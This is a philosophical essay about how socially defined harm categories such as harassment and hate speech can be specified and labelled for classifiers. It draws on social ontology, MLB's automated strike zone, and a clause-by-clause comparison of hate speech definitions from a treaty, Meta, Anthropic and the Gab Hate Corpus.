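Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, uses money as a counterexample to the claim that people cannot be wrong about some features of their institutions. On a rival view, money is whatever works as money. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, give the example of prisons that ban cash, where cigarettes could serve as a medium of exchange whether or not the prisoners recognised them as money. By contrast, people recognise one-cent euro coins as money but rarely buy anything with them.

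In four studies, Guala and colleagues asked people whether objects such as shells, cigarettes, notes and coins were money. Participants reliably counted shells and cigarettes as money only when the society described was using them as currency. Many still called old notes and coins money after they had fallen out of use. Answers about these split between full agreement that they were money and full disagreement.

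This split shows how hard it may be to say what a community has accepted, even for something people use every day. It doesn't refute Thomasson, whose principle concerns what a community accepts, not how individuals answer a questionnaire. But her argument covers only conditions that a community has accepted, and people who share the word "harassment" may not share a set of conditions for it.

### Whether mind-dependence makes a category unreal

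Some philosophers say that social kinds are not real because they depend on minds. If these philosophers were right, a specification of harassment might have nothing to describe.

Khalidi regards mind-dependence as irrelevant to whether something is real. Dogs and polyethylene exist because people bred or made them, and they are as real as anything else. A critic could answer that minds merely caused dogs to exist, whereas minds are part of what money is. But minds are also part of what pains and beliefs are, and pains and beliefs are real, unlike unicorns. Khalidi adds that tigers would not exist without life, and nobody considers them less real for that reason.

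Khalidi also doubts whether Searle can call money ontologically subjective and still treat judgments about it as objective. Sherlock Holmes is a product of people's minds, so it isn't an objective fact about the world that he lived at 221B Baker Street. If money were like Holmes, facts about money wouldn't be objective either. Khalidi avoids this conclusion by denying that money is like Holmes. The two philosophers disagree about what social things are, but they agree that a person can be wrong about whether a bill is money, and this agreement matters more for labelling.

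Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, examines several accounts of how social kinds might depend on minds. She argues that each account either fails to establish the dependence or fails to show that it makes social kinds unreal. For example, a woman's knowledge that Sacramento is the capital of California depends partly on her believing it, but it doesn't follow that anything about her state of mind is unreal. Mason concludes that dependence on minds is no reason to deny that social kinds are real, though she does not claim to have proved that they are.

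She argues that if people began to use the word "money" for anything yellow, they would be using the old word for a different kind of thing, and money itself would not have become yellow. By the same reasoning, a platform that rewrites its definition of harassment is using the same name for a different class, so labels that were correct under the old definition may be wrong under the new one. The emergency-braking project avoided this confusion by numbering each version of its rules, and a platform could do the same.

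In *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, Ereshefsky (2019) proposes requiring classifications to be defeasible, meaning open to revision or rejection, instead of asking whether scientific kinds are independent of minds. This suggests asking, for each part of a harm category, what evidence could show that a label was wrong.

### Harassment, element by element

A category can depend on people through its constituents and through its sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) draws this distinction using the example of animal sacrifice. The constituents are the features an act must have to count as a sacrifice. The sources are the facts about a society that explain why it has such a category, with those boundaries.

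In these terms, the pedestrian class has social sources but physical constituents. Some constituents of harassment are attitudes and norms, while others are physical.

Because written definitions of harm categories vary, this section uses a simple hypothetical rule in which a platform forbids sending one person repeated, unwanted and abusive messages. Each part of the rule depends on something different.

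| Element | What it depends on | Could every labeller be wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated | A count of messages | Yes |
| Unwanted | The recipient's attitude | Yes |
| Abusive | A norm about how people may treat one another | Yes, unless the standard is the labellers' own reaction |
| Violation | The platform's rules | Yes, unless the labellers' decision is itself the ruling |

Applying the word "repeated" requires a convention for what counts as one message. If someone sends "hey", "are you" and "there" within ten seconds, these could be counted as three messages or as one sentence sent in three pieces. The platform has to choose, just as engineers had to choose which part of a pedestrian's body marks her position. It must also decide how many messages, within what period, count as repeated. After that, the server's timestamps show whether the messages were repeated, and any labeller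 whose count disagrees with them is wrong.

"Unwanted" resembles the pain in the back because it depends entirely on one person's mind, in this case the recipient's. She only has to want the messages to stop, and doesn't need the concept of harassment or an opinion about the platform's rules. Labellers infer what she wants from evidence such as a request to stop or a long silence, and that evidence can mislead all of them. For example, a frightened teenager might answer with a laughing emoji to keep the sender calm. If five labellers see the emoji and mark the messages as welcome, all five are wrong, and her later account could reveal the mistake.

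The recipient may have wanted the messages on Friday but not on Sunday, so the rule has to specify a time. She may also have mixed feelings, in which case there may be no definite answer. More labellers would not produce one, because she has no settled attitude.

For "abusive", the platform first has to choose a standard, such as that of the teammates who trade insults or that of their school. Each is a different context C in Searle's formula. Once the platform has chosen, say, the team's standard, it can find out what the members treat as going too far. They may rebuke a player who jokes about someone's dead brother and laugh at everything else. Like Thomasson's outsider, a labeller in another country who has never met them can learn their norm without sharing it, but she can also get it wrong.

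"Violation" has two meanings that are easily confused. A message may violate the rules by meeting the conditions written in them, or it may be a violation because someone with authority has ruled it one. A violation in the second sense is like permanent residence, because it depends on a decision about the particular case. Mason discusses the philosopher Ásta's account of such "conferred" properties. People with the right standing confer a property on someone when they *perceive* that person to have some other, underlying property, so a false perception may be enough.

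Suppose a platform's reviewer misreads a joke between sisters and suspends one of them. The message now counts as a violation because the reviewer ruled it one, but it never broke the rules, so the suspended sister has grounds for an appeal. A developer has to decide whether a classifier should predict rulings or detect messages that break the rules. The record of rulings, mistakes included, is the ground truth for predicting rulings, but it is only evidence of which messages break the rules. Labellers whom a contractor hires to prepare training data usually have no authority to make rulings, so their labels can be wrong whichever target the developer chooses.

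Hate speech divides in a similar way. A rule might forbid expressing contempt for people because they belong to a listed group. Like racism in Khalidi's example, the contempt requires an attitude towards a group, but the speaker need not have the concept of hate speech and may sincerely deny feeling any contempt. The list, however, is stipulated. If it includes religions but not occupations, a post expressing contempt for nurses does not break the rule, even if it disgusts the labellers. Anyone who thinks the list should be longer is criticising the rule, not the label.

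### A society with no word for it

Whether harassment could exist in a society with no word for it depends on what else the society lacks.

In a hypothetical village whose language has no word for harassment, a man visits a widow every evening, although she has told him to stay away. Her neighbours tell him that he is behaving badly and stop inviting him to their homes. His visits are repeated and unwanted, and they break a norm that the villagers clearly hold. The case differs from harassment on a platform only in that he visits in person and there are no platform rules. It would be odd to say that his visits became harassment only when the villagers learned the word.

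Khalidi and Thomasson say the same of racism, which they argue existed before anyone had thoughts about racism as such. Searle still disagrees. By Khalidi's account, he objects that racists assign a lower status to certain people, and nobody can have such a status unless someone represents it. Khalidi replies that this requires racists to represent *race*, but not racism. Similarly, the villagers need some thought such as "you should leave her alone once she has told you to go", but no thought about harassment.

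The man's visits are literally harassment in the ordinary sense, because harassment is not an office and nobody needs to certify what is happening to the widow. By contrast, Khalidi considers it only a figure of speech to call Pericles the prime minister of Athens. Pericles dominated Athenian politics for decades, but there was no such office and nobody appointed him to it. Calling a message a "violation" before a platform has rules is also only a figure of speech, because there are no rules for the message to break.

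In a second village, the man calls every evening and the widow dreads it, but everyone, including her, thinks that a man may call wherever he likes. The number of visits and her dread are the same as in the first village. The villagers' standards don't class the visits as abusive, so the visits are not harassment under a definition that refers to those standards. An outsider who applies her own society's norms would say that they are. The two judgments don't contradict each other if each is made relative to a stated norm.

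But the visitor may mean that the visits wrong the widow whatever anyone in either society thinks. If so, "abusive" refers to a moral fact rather than a social norm, and the whole village can be mistaken. Thomasson's argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to conditions that a community sets for its own institutional kinds, and the visitor denies that abuse is one of these. Whether such moral facts exist is a much older dispute. Labellers can be wrong whether "abusive" refers to a norm or a moral fact, since they may misjudge the village's norm or share the village's moral mistake.

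So harassment can occur where people have no word for it, but if local norms define it, it cannot occur without a norm. It still differs in this way from the category of pedestrians, since a person can be a pedestrian whether or not any norm exists.

### Depending on minds without depending on labellers

The result for labelling can be stated compactly. For a given series of messages, let *n* be the count, *w* the recipient's attitude, *s* the norm of the chosen community and *r* the platform's rule. Whether the messages break the rule is then a function of these four:

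*H* = *f*(*n*, *w*, *s*, *r*)

*H* is mind-dependent because a change in *w* or *s* can change it. For example, the answer would be no if the recipient had enjoyed the messages. *H* is also labeller-independent because the labellers' verdict, *v*, is not one of its inputs. If every labeller switches from yes to no while *n*, *w*, *s* and *r* stay the same, *H* does not change, and the labellers have gone either from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

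The labellers may belong to the community whose norm is *s*, in which case their attitudes help to make up the norm. Their verdicts on particular threads still do not, because a verdict is different from a general view of how people should treat one another, and may rest on a misreading of who wrote what. And in a community of a million people, five labellers could change even their general views without changing the norm.

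The gap between the labelers' view and the group's norm narrows as the group shrinks. If six friends label messages from their own group chat, and a message counts as abuse only if all six agree, their shared view of what is abusive is the norm. They could still miscount the messages, and five of them could still be wrong about whether the sixth was hurt.

Thomasson's protection from error therefore does not extend to labellers. It applies to the community that accepts the conditions for a category, and it covers only what those conditions are. Labellers are usually a few people working for someone else, and they judge whether particular cases meet the conditions. They can be wrong about harassment even though society creates the category.

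Labels for harassment are still hard to check. The timestamps are on a server, but the recipient may never tell anyone what she felt, and finding out a community's norm may take months. A developer could have good reasons to use labellers' verdicts as a substitute, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

### Where the judge's own reaction may be the standard

Some elements may nevertheless depend on how people respond, as the beauty of the moon does. The guidelines for the Instagram messages include the words "threatening" and "degrading". Whether a message is threatening may depend on what the sender meant or on whether the recipient was afraid, and labellers can be wrong about both. It is harder to say what makes a message degrading, and the best answer may be that people find it so.

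The meaning of "degrading" then depends on whose reaction is the standard. If it is the recipient's, "degrading" works like "unwanted". If it is the labeller's own, her verdict can be careless or insincere but cannot otherwise be mistaken, and two labellers who disagree may both be reporting correctly. The element is then labeller-dependent, and a specification that relies on it must identify whose reactions count.

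A third possibility is that a message is degrading if most members of some community would find it so. This standard consists entirely of reactions, but a panel of labellers can still get it wrong. Suppose 60% of a large community would find a certain message degrading, and a developer picks three members at random to vote on it. The chance that at most one of them finds it degrading is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352

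so the panel would give the wrong answer about 35% of the time. For a panel of 101 people the figure is about 2%. This is ordinary sampling error, and a developer can reduce it with more labellers as long as they come from the right community.

More labellers would not help where the community has no view yet. When people first receive a new sort of message, such as a faked video of themselves, there may be no norm about it, and most people may be undecided. Somebody then has to extend existing norms to cover it, much as judges do when a case differs from every precedent. A labeller who marks the video as abusive may help create the standard for judging later ones, but only if people with some standing in the community adopt her verdict.

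## Social categories with exact membership tests

A class can depend entirely on social norms and still be easy to specify if a recognised authority has written down exactly what belongs to it, in terms that anyone can measure. Several classes that a self-driving car has to recognise come close to this.

A stop line is a stripe of paint where the law requires drivers to stop. Without traffic law the stripe would be only paint. In Searle's formula, the paint is X and the stop line is Y. Lanes and traffic signs also get their force from traffic law. So does a police officer directing traffic, whose raised hand drivers must obey even when the light is green. The *nuScenes* pedestrian class includes police officers but leaves out this authority.

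A camera can't detect legal force, so a detector looks for visible markers of it, such as a white stripe across the lane, a red octagon or a uniform. This usually works well, because road authorities chose the markers so that drivers new to the area could recognise them at speed. Pedestrians weren't designed to be recognisable, so a stop sign is probably easier to define for a classifier than a pedestrian is, even though only the sign's status comes from law.

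### When the marker and the status come apart

Someone going to a costume party may be wearing a police uniform, and a plain-clothes officer may direct traffic. After roadworks, old lane lines may still show beside the new ones, and snow can hide a line that is still in force.

A closer look at a mannequin shows that it is plastic, but it may not show whether someone in a police uniform is an officer or whether a painted line is a current lane boundary. A party guest could have borrowed a real uniform, and the old paint may be identical to the new. The answer is in a record elsewhere, such as the police force's list of officers or the highway authority's current plan of the road. The status is definite even though it is hard to see, so a labeller who marks the old line as a lane boundary is wrong, and the plan would show the error.

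A specification must therefore state whether the detector should find the marker or the status. Labellers can mark every painted line from the image alone, but they may need a map to mark only the lines in force. For people directing traffic, a developer might deliberately ignore official status and make the car slow down for anyone who stands in the road and signals it to stop, because the car could hit that person just as easily whether or not they are an officer.

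"Drivable space" can mean either ground that a car can physically cross or ground that it may lawfully use. The physical sense depends on slope, surface, obstacles and the car itself. A flat, empty pavement is drivable in the physical sense but not in the legal sense. If the guidelines are unclear about which sense applies, two careful labellers can disagree about the pavement without either making a mistake.

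The legal sense is often more exact than the physical one. A bus lane that opens to cars at 7 pm changes status at that minute, although the asphalt looks the same. Whether a car can cross a muddy field, by contrast, may be uncertain until somebody tries. A self-driving car may need to track both senses, since a driver about to hit a child might rightly swerve onto an empty pavement.

### The strike zone

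Baseball has a socially defined class with a numerical membership test. A pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, who may swing or let it pass. When the batter lets it pass, the umpire calls it a strike if it went through the strike zone, an imaginary region above a slab called home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

Major League Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone by the batter's body as he stands ready to swing. The top is midway between his shoulders and the top of his uniform trousers, and the bottom is at the hollow beneath his kneecap. Defector's *What Is A Strike* notes that reasonable people may disagree about where that hollow is, and that a fashion for high-waisted trousers might raise the zone.

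People chose the boundaries of baseball's strike zone and have changed them several times. According to MLB's history of the rule, *Strike Zone*, batters in 1876 told the umpire whether they wanted high or low pitches. The league set the top of the zone at the armpits in 1950, the shoulders in 1963 and the armpits again in 1969. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (Tallarita, 2026) explains the 1969 change as a response to pitchers' dominance, which had made games less engaging.

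In 2026 MLB began to let players appeal to cameras, under what it calls the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System. In its announcement, MLB (2025) defined the automated zone as a flat rectangle in the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide like the plate itself, with

top = 0.535 × the batter's height

bottom = 0.27 × the batter's height

For a six-foot batter, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, whether or not the batter crouches. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, so the centre of the ball can pass almost an inch and a half outside it.

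An extra inch in a player's recorded height would raise the top of his strike zone by more than half an inch. MLB therefore has independent testers measure players standing straight without cleats, and a research institute checks the results, according to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026).

The league adjusted the test when its results looked wrong. The rulebook's zone is three-dimensional, and MLB first tried a three-dimensional automated version, but curving pitches nicked its edges and the strike calls seemed inconsistent. With a flat zone at the front of the plate, slow curveballs counted as strikes even when they landed in the dirt, calls that the guide says "no one who watches baseball would agree" with. A league official told AARP, for *How MLB Robot Umpires Work*, that which zone to use was probably the hardest question in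 the trials.

The rulebook keeps its old definition, so the camera system can classify a pitch as a ball even when it is a strike under the rulebook. BroBible reported a possible example from March 2026, when an umpire called Giancarlo Stanton of the New York Yankees out on a sinking pitch. The camera showed the pitch missing the zone by less than a tenth of an inch at the middle of the plate, but it may have been inside the rulebook's zone at the front.

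A category with an exact definition can still be measured with error. Twelve cameras track the ball with a margin of error of about one-sixth of an inch, according to the league's *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*. Of the first 175 challenges, Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, counted a dozen on pitches within that margin and 42 that were decided by less than half an inch. The system rules on these pitches the same way as any others. Some of the closest rulings are probably wrong, but the definition still gives each pitch a correct call.

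### The umpire and the camera

In an old baseball story, one umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, a second says he calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The rulebook gives the third umpire some support. Snyder notes in *Snyder's Soapbox* that it defines a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire".

A baseball umpire's call was final, but it could still be mistaken, because the call alone did not make a pitch a strike. The league graded calls against ball-tracking data, and in 2025 it cut the allowance for near misses from two inches to three-quarters of an inch. Umpires were never free to call pitches however they wished, unlike those in an imaginary version of baseball that Tallarita discusses, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin took from Hart.

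The challenge system lets players get some of those bad calls reversed. The batter, pitcher or catcher has about two seconds to challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the camera confirms the umpire's call. According to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, and 5,686 succeeded.

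Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean umpires were wrong 54% of the time. In the 2025 spring trial, players challenged only 2.6% of the pitches that umpires had to call. On the rest, the umpire's call still decides what happens in the game. Early in the 2026 season, an umpire called out George Springer of the Toronto Blue Jays on a pitch that Passan reports was 4.3 inches outside the zone. Springer challenged and the camera reversed the call, but he would have been out if Toronto had used up its challenges.

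The camera's ruling can also differ from the rule. In May 2026 Shea Langeliers of the Athletics challenged a strike, and the umpire announced that the system had confirmed the call. *Athletics get wrong end of an apparent ABS mistake against the Yankees* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the league's own replay then showed the pitch 0.8 inches too low. The Athletics still lost their challenge. As with the suspended sister whose joke a reviewer misread, the rule apparently didn't support the ruling.

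Tallarita objects to treating umpires' departures from the written strike zone as mere errors. Umpires enlarge the zone to speed up a slow game, and they call higher strikes for young children, whose games would otherwise take too long. On this view, calling strikes is interpretation guided by shared ideas of how the game should go, and full automation would turn baseball into a different game.

MLB's figures support part of this. The zone that umpires call is more rounded than the automated one and, at its extremes, extends from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height. For the six-foot batter, that is about two inches lower at the bottom and an inch and a half higher at the top. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, treats the new system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is" in *Automated Balls and Strikes*. It now uses the automated zone but has left its earlier grades on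 the old method.

Baseball got an exact test for strikes partly by changing what counts as a strike. The strike zone is therefore weaker evidence that an existing social concept can be made exact, but it still shows that a class can be both socially defined and exact. Tallarita's argument is about whether people should want such a class, and many players and coaches don't want the exact test applied to every pitch. In a 2023 survey of both groups in the top minor league, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred umpires alone and 16% preferred full automation.

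The exactness also covers only one part of the rule, the location of the pitch, which a camera can check to a fraction of an inch. A pitch that the batter swings at and misses is a strike wherever it goes, but the rulebook doesn't define a swing, so calling one still takes judgment. When a batter starts to swing and stops, umpires look at whether the bat passed over the plate or the wrists turned. Tallarita regards these tests as imperfect substitutes for a vague standard.

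### What harm categories lack

MLB could make the strike zone exact because players accept its authority to set the rules. The committee that adopted the system had six owners, four players and an umpire, and players who disliked the result still had to play by it. A fan with better cameras could publish a different zone, but it wouldn't change the calls in a game.

The league could also measure what it needed to, the ball's position and the batter's height. People accepted the results, including close calls that the cameras might have got wrong. Defector calls it "philosophically wrong" always to defer to the machine, but finds nothing functionally faulty in the new game. The league changed the test when people rejected its results, as they did with the curveballs in the dirt.

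A platform has similar authority over its own rules, so it could make "repeated" exact, for example by setting the limit at ten messages in a day after a request to stop. But it can't decide what its users mean by "harassment", and many of them will judge the rule by that meaning. "Abusive" is harder to make exact because it has no measurable marker. Counting swear words wouldn't work, because the teammates who trade insults may use dozens, while the thirty messages to the teenager contain none.

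People would also be less willing to accept the results. Under the ten-message limit, someone could send nine messages meant to frighten without breaking the rule, while a worried sister who wrote ten times to ask "are you safe?" would break it. A baseball team that loses a close call usually loses only one pitch and may gain from the next call, but the teenager can't expect a later decision to make up for a bad one.

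The list of protected groups is an exact part of the definition of hate speech, but no instrument measures contempt. A listed prohibited item is much more like baseball's strike zone. For example, an online marketplace might ban certain recalled child car seats and list them by model number. The class is socially constituted, because the ban exists only as a rule that people made. But sellers accept the marketplace's authority over what they may sell there, and anyone can check a model number. Most people would probably tolerate an occasional odd result, such as the removal of an advert for a seat whose owner had repaired the fault.

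Sellers can still leave out the number or photograph the seat from the front, so that the advert doesn't show the marker of the seat's status. A classifier and every labeller might then miss the advert, but a buyer could check the status by turning the seat over.

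## How harm categories are defined and who defines them

An online marketplace can ban recalled car seats by listing their model numbers, but hate speech can't be listed that way, so the people who regulate or study it have to define it in words. Their definitions differ enough that a post can be hate speech under one but not another, even when everyone agrees on what the post means.

### Four definitions, clause by clause

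Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, is the nearest thing to a worldwide legal definition of hate speech. It requires states to ban any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, though it doesn't use the term "hate speech".

Meta's current *Hateful conduct* policy covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It bans direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, based on ten "protected characteristics", including race, religious affiliation, disability and sexual orientation. It sorts these attacks into two tiers. The more severe tier includes slurs and comparisons with insects, and the other includes insults and calls for exclusion.

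Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has a *Usage Policy* that forbids using its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote" violent extremism, terrorism or "hateful behavior". The policy doesn't define "hateful behavior". A separate clause forbids promoting practices or behaviours that discriminate on the basis of protected attributes.

The Gab Hate Corpus is a research dataset of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three people labelled each post for "hate-based rhetoric", which the researchers define as language intended to attack the dignity of a group by inciting violence or hatred. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corpus researchers built their categories from legal precedents, earlier labelling schemes, psychology and sociology.

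| Clause | Treaty | Meta | Anthropic | Gab Hate Corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected groups | National, racial and religious | Ten characteristics, with partial cover for migrants and for age | Eight named attributes, introduced by "including" | Groups of people, in practice including political ones |
| Intent | Implied by "advocacy" | Matters mainly for exceptions | Not mentioned | Required |
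| Incitement | Required | Not required | One of several ways to break the rule | Required, to violence or hatred |
| Likely effect | Not a separate condition | Only for attacks on concepts or practices | Not mentioned | Not required |

The lists of groups differ in length and in how they work. Meta protects migrants only from the more severe attacks. It gives occupations some protection when a post mentions them with a protected characteristic, so an insult aimed at nurses may stay up while the same insult aimed at Muslim nurses comes down.

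Doubt about a writer's intent favours the writer under the corpus's definition but counts against her under Meta's. A labeller who doubts that a writer meant to attack anyone has a reason not to apply the corpus's label. Meta mostly treats intent as an excuse. People may repeat a slur to condemn it, or use it about themselves, if their intention is clear, but the company may remove the post if it isn't.

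Likely effect matters in only one of Meta's clauses. Meta normally allows attacks on a religious practice, for example, because a practice is not a person. But it may remove an attack that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination, based on signs such as an approaching election or recent violence against the religious group. The same sentence could be acceptable at one time and not at another, so a labeller would need to know the circumstances to classify it.

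### One post under all four

Suppose an adult posts "Bisexual people are all mentally ill" on Facebook and means it.

The treaty does not require any state to ban the post, because Article 20 does not list sexual orientation among its grounds and the post does not urge anyone to do anything. A state may still ban it under a broader domestic law.

Meta would also leave the post up, but for a different reason. Its policy protects sexual orientation and normally treats calling a protected group mentally ill as a forbidden insult, but it allows such claims "when based on gender or sexual orientation". If the post were about Catholics, Meta's policy would require its removal.

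Anthropic's rules apply only if the writer asked Claude for help. The post does not promote any discriminatory practice, so whether it breaks the rules depends on whether it promotes "hateful behavior". Many people would say it does, but the policy's wording doesn't settle this. A teacher who asked for the same sentence for a lesson about prejudice would probably not be breaking the rule, because Anthropic regulates how people use its products rather than the sentences themselves.

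The post is probably hateful under the Gab Hate Corpus's definition. It targets a group, and a claim that a group is inferior counts as an attack on its dignity under the corpus's labelling rules.

Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025, and Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* described the result as "significantly broadening the content allowed". The old policy's list of forbidden insults included "mentally ill", with no exception for gender or sexual orientation. The rewrite also dropped a ban on statements that a protected group does not exist. That ban would have covered "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing", which *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of erasing a group. A classifier that perfectly reproduced Meta's 2024 decisions would now remove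 posts that Meta permits.

Meta also changed its terms. It used to define "hate speech", which it said creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence. It now defines "hateful conduct" and has deleted both claims. Anthropic changed its wording similarly. In 2023 it barred users from encouraging "hate speech" or discriminatory practices based on several listed attributes "or any other identifying trait". The current policy omits both phrases and adds caste and disability to the list.

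A company can apply two thresholds at the same time. On Meta's platforms, a charity may quote a slur in a post condemning it but may not pay to promote that post, because Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers forbid slurs in any context.

### Taking definitions apart

Korre and colleagues compared definitions of hate speech using componential analysis, a method from linguistics that breaks the meaning of a word into features that are present or absent. "Mother", for instance, has the features *parent* and *female*. The researchers split each definition into the target, the intent and the act, and recorded which components it contained.

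The researchers collected 493 definitions from laws, Wikipedia, dictionaries, research papers and the rules of online platforms. The number exaggerates the variety, since 278 of the definitions come from nine platforms and companies that publish the same text in many languages. To avoid adding their own interpretations, the researchers recorded a component only if the definition contained that word or a derivative. This exaggerates the differences between definitions, because "harm" and "hurt" count as different components.

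The comparison still exposes mismatches between datasets and laws. A dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic takes its definition from an encyclopaedia of the American constitution, and that definition covers gender and sexual orientation. Korre and colleagues found neither in the laws of Israel, Jordan or Syria, where people speak Levantine Arabic, and the Syrian text mentioned only race. A classifier trained on the dataset would not be detecting what those laws prohibit, though this doesn't make the dataset wrong.

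The researchers also tested whether the wording of a definition affects what a language model classifies as hateful. They gave three models 500 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, half of them labelled hateful, along with one of three definitions. With the corpus's own definition, Llama 3 found 147 of the 250 hateful posts. With a longer definition from the Macedonian Wikipedia, it found 183, but its false positives rose from 24 to 36. Many of the additional posts attacked liberals, communists or undocumented migrants. The people who labelled the corpus seem to have counted as hateful some attacks that a reader of its short definition might not.

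One post labelled hateful reads "Real friends don't let their friends get infected with communism". Meta would presumably allow it, because communism is an idea and political belief is not a protected characteristic. Llama 3 classified it as harmless even under the Wikipedia definition, which includes political views. The other two models did slightly worse with the longer definition than with the corpus's own. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on their own concept of hate speech, whatever definition they are given. Adding a clause to the instructions therefore doesn't ensure that a model will apply it.

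Asking about each clause separately may work better. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, replaced the question "is this hate speech?" with ten yes-or-no questions drawn from the definitions of international bodies and platforms:

1. Does the text target people for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or hostile?
3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
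5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it advocate discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten harm or wish for it?
8. Does it incite or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting or mocking it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

A language model answers each question in a separate session, so that one answer can't influence another, and nobody asks it whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, which is a short flow chart learned from labelled examples, then turns the ten answers into a verdict:

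verdict = *f*(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*₁₀)

Two bodies that agree on all ten answers can still disagree about whether a post is hate speech, because they can use different rules *f*. For the post about bisexual people, the answers to questions 1, 2, 9 and 10 are yes, question 4 is arguable, and the rest are no. The post is hate speech under a rule that requires a protected target and hostility (*q*₁ and *q*₂), but not under a rule closer to the treaty, which requires a protected target and a call for discrimination or violence (*q*₁ and either *q*₆ or *q*₈).

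Ten questions are too few to express Meta's policy, because its exception depends on which characteristic the writer attacks and which insult they use, and none of the questions covers either. The first question also can't be answered until someone lists the protected characteristics, and people disagree about what belongs on that list.

Girón and colleagues tested the checklist with eight language models on five datasets. They measured how often each method ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. The checklist beat the direct question in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. For one of the larger models, the score on the HateXplain dataset rose from 0.625 to 0.802. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its decision trees were trained on other labelled datasets while the direct question included no examples. Models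 fully trained on one dataset usually did better than the checklist on that dataset, but generally lost more accuracy when tested on others.

Girón and colleagues regard the checklist as protection against bad labels, but one of their examples shows the risk of treating it that way. Labellers had marked a post containing a racial slur as not hateful, which the researchers call a clear mistake. But the post used a spelling common among Black speakers, and the labellers may have read it as in-group speech, which many definitions treat differently. Researchers can use the checklist to find labels that disagree with its verdict, but not to determine which is right.

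### What gives each body its authority

The treaty binds states because they agreed to it, and some agreed only in part. The United States joined with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its constitution protects. A national legislature, by contrast, can restrict people's speech without their consent, and courts decide what its laws mean in hard cases.

Meta has authority over its services because it owns them and people accept its terms to use them. It can decide what stays on Facebook but not what is lawful, so a post can comply with its policy and still be illegal. Meta directs users in the European Union to a separate procedure if they believe a post breaks their country's hate speech laws.

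Anthropic has the same kind of authority over the use of its products. Its Safeguards Team enforces the rules, and the company can warn users or suspend their access. It may also agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, so one company can apply more than one set of rules.

The Gab Hate Corpus may use any definition of "hate-based rhetoric" for its own study, since nobody else has to follow it. But if the paper or its readers draw conclusions about hate speech in general, other people can object that the definition leaves something out.

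On Thomasson's account, a body that sets the conditions for its own category can't be wrong about what they are. A Meta reviewer who leaves up the post about bisexual people is applying the policy correctly. Someone who replies "but that's hate speech" need not think the reviewer misread the policy. They may be using the ordinary concept of hate speech, which Meta has no authority to define.

Wallach and colleagues would call the critic's objection conceptual, because it concerns the definition itself. If the reviewer had also left up the post about Catholics, the objection would be operational, because it would concern how the reviewer applied the definition. Meta would then have to accept the objection by Meta's own standards.

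Meta could answer the critic by pointing to its reason for the exception, which refers to "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". That is a reason to permit the post, not a reason to think it isn't hateful. A company could consistently hold that a post is hate speech and that it should stay up. A removal policy determines what the company will take down, and it defines hate speech only if we assume that the company removes all hate speech and nothing else.

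Even with this answer, Meta can be criticized on the basis of its own aims. Its policy begins with the belief that people speak and form connections more readily if nobody attacks them for their identity. If such claims make bisexual users post less, the exception works against that aim, and researchers could test whether this happens. Defenders of the exception could reply that a ban would make some religious users post less. Evidence about both groups would help, much as braking tests help an engineer decide whether to group wheelchair users with riders. But braking tests serve the agreed aim of not hitting anyone, while here somebody has to decide how much each group's freedom to speak matters.

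Facebook acknowledged in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) that words affect people differently depending on their community, language or background. Its standards still apply to everyone in the world, but the current policy makes some allowance for these differences by treating certain local words as stand-ins for protected characteristics.

### From a concept to a measurement

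A definition that satisfies lawyers or policy staff may still be too loose to test. Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels and argue that AI developers often jump from the first, the background concept, to the third, the measurement instrument, without settling on the second, a systematised concept. Two well-known tests for stereotypes, for example, relied on paid online workers but didn't specify whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves, and the results don't show what they decided.

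In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied the step that developers tend to skip. Hate-based rhetoric was one of their two concepts, and their work lets readers follow it through all four levels.

The background concept is everything people understand by hateful language, including the disagreements about groups, intent and incitement, before anyone has ruled anything out.

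Agarwal and colleagues write their systematised concept, which is one explicit version of the concept of hate-based rhetoric, as patterns with slots. One pattern is text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it. The target group can be defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, for example. The hate expression can be a slur, a dehumanising comparison or a negative stereotype, which they define as a claim that a whole group shares an unfavourable trait. The post about bisexual people fits this pattern, so it is hate-based rhetoric under this version of the concept.

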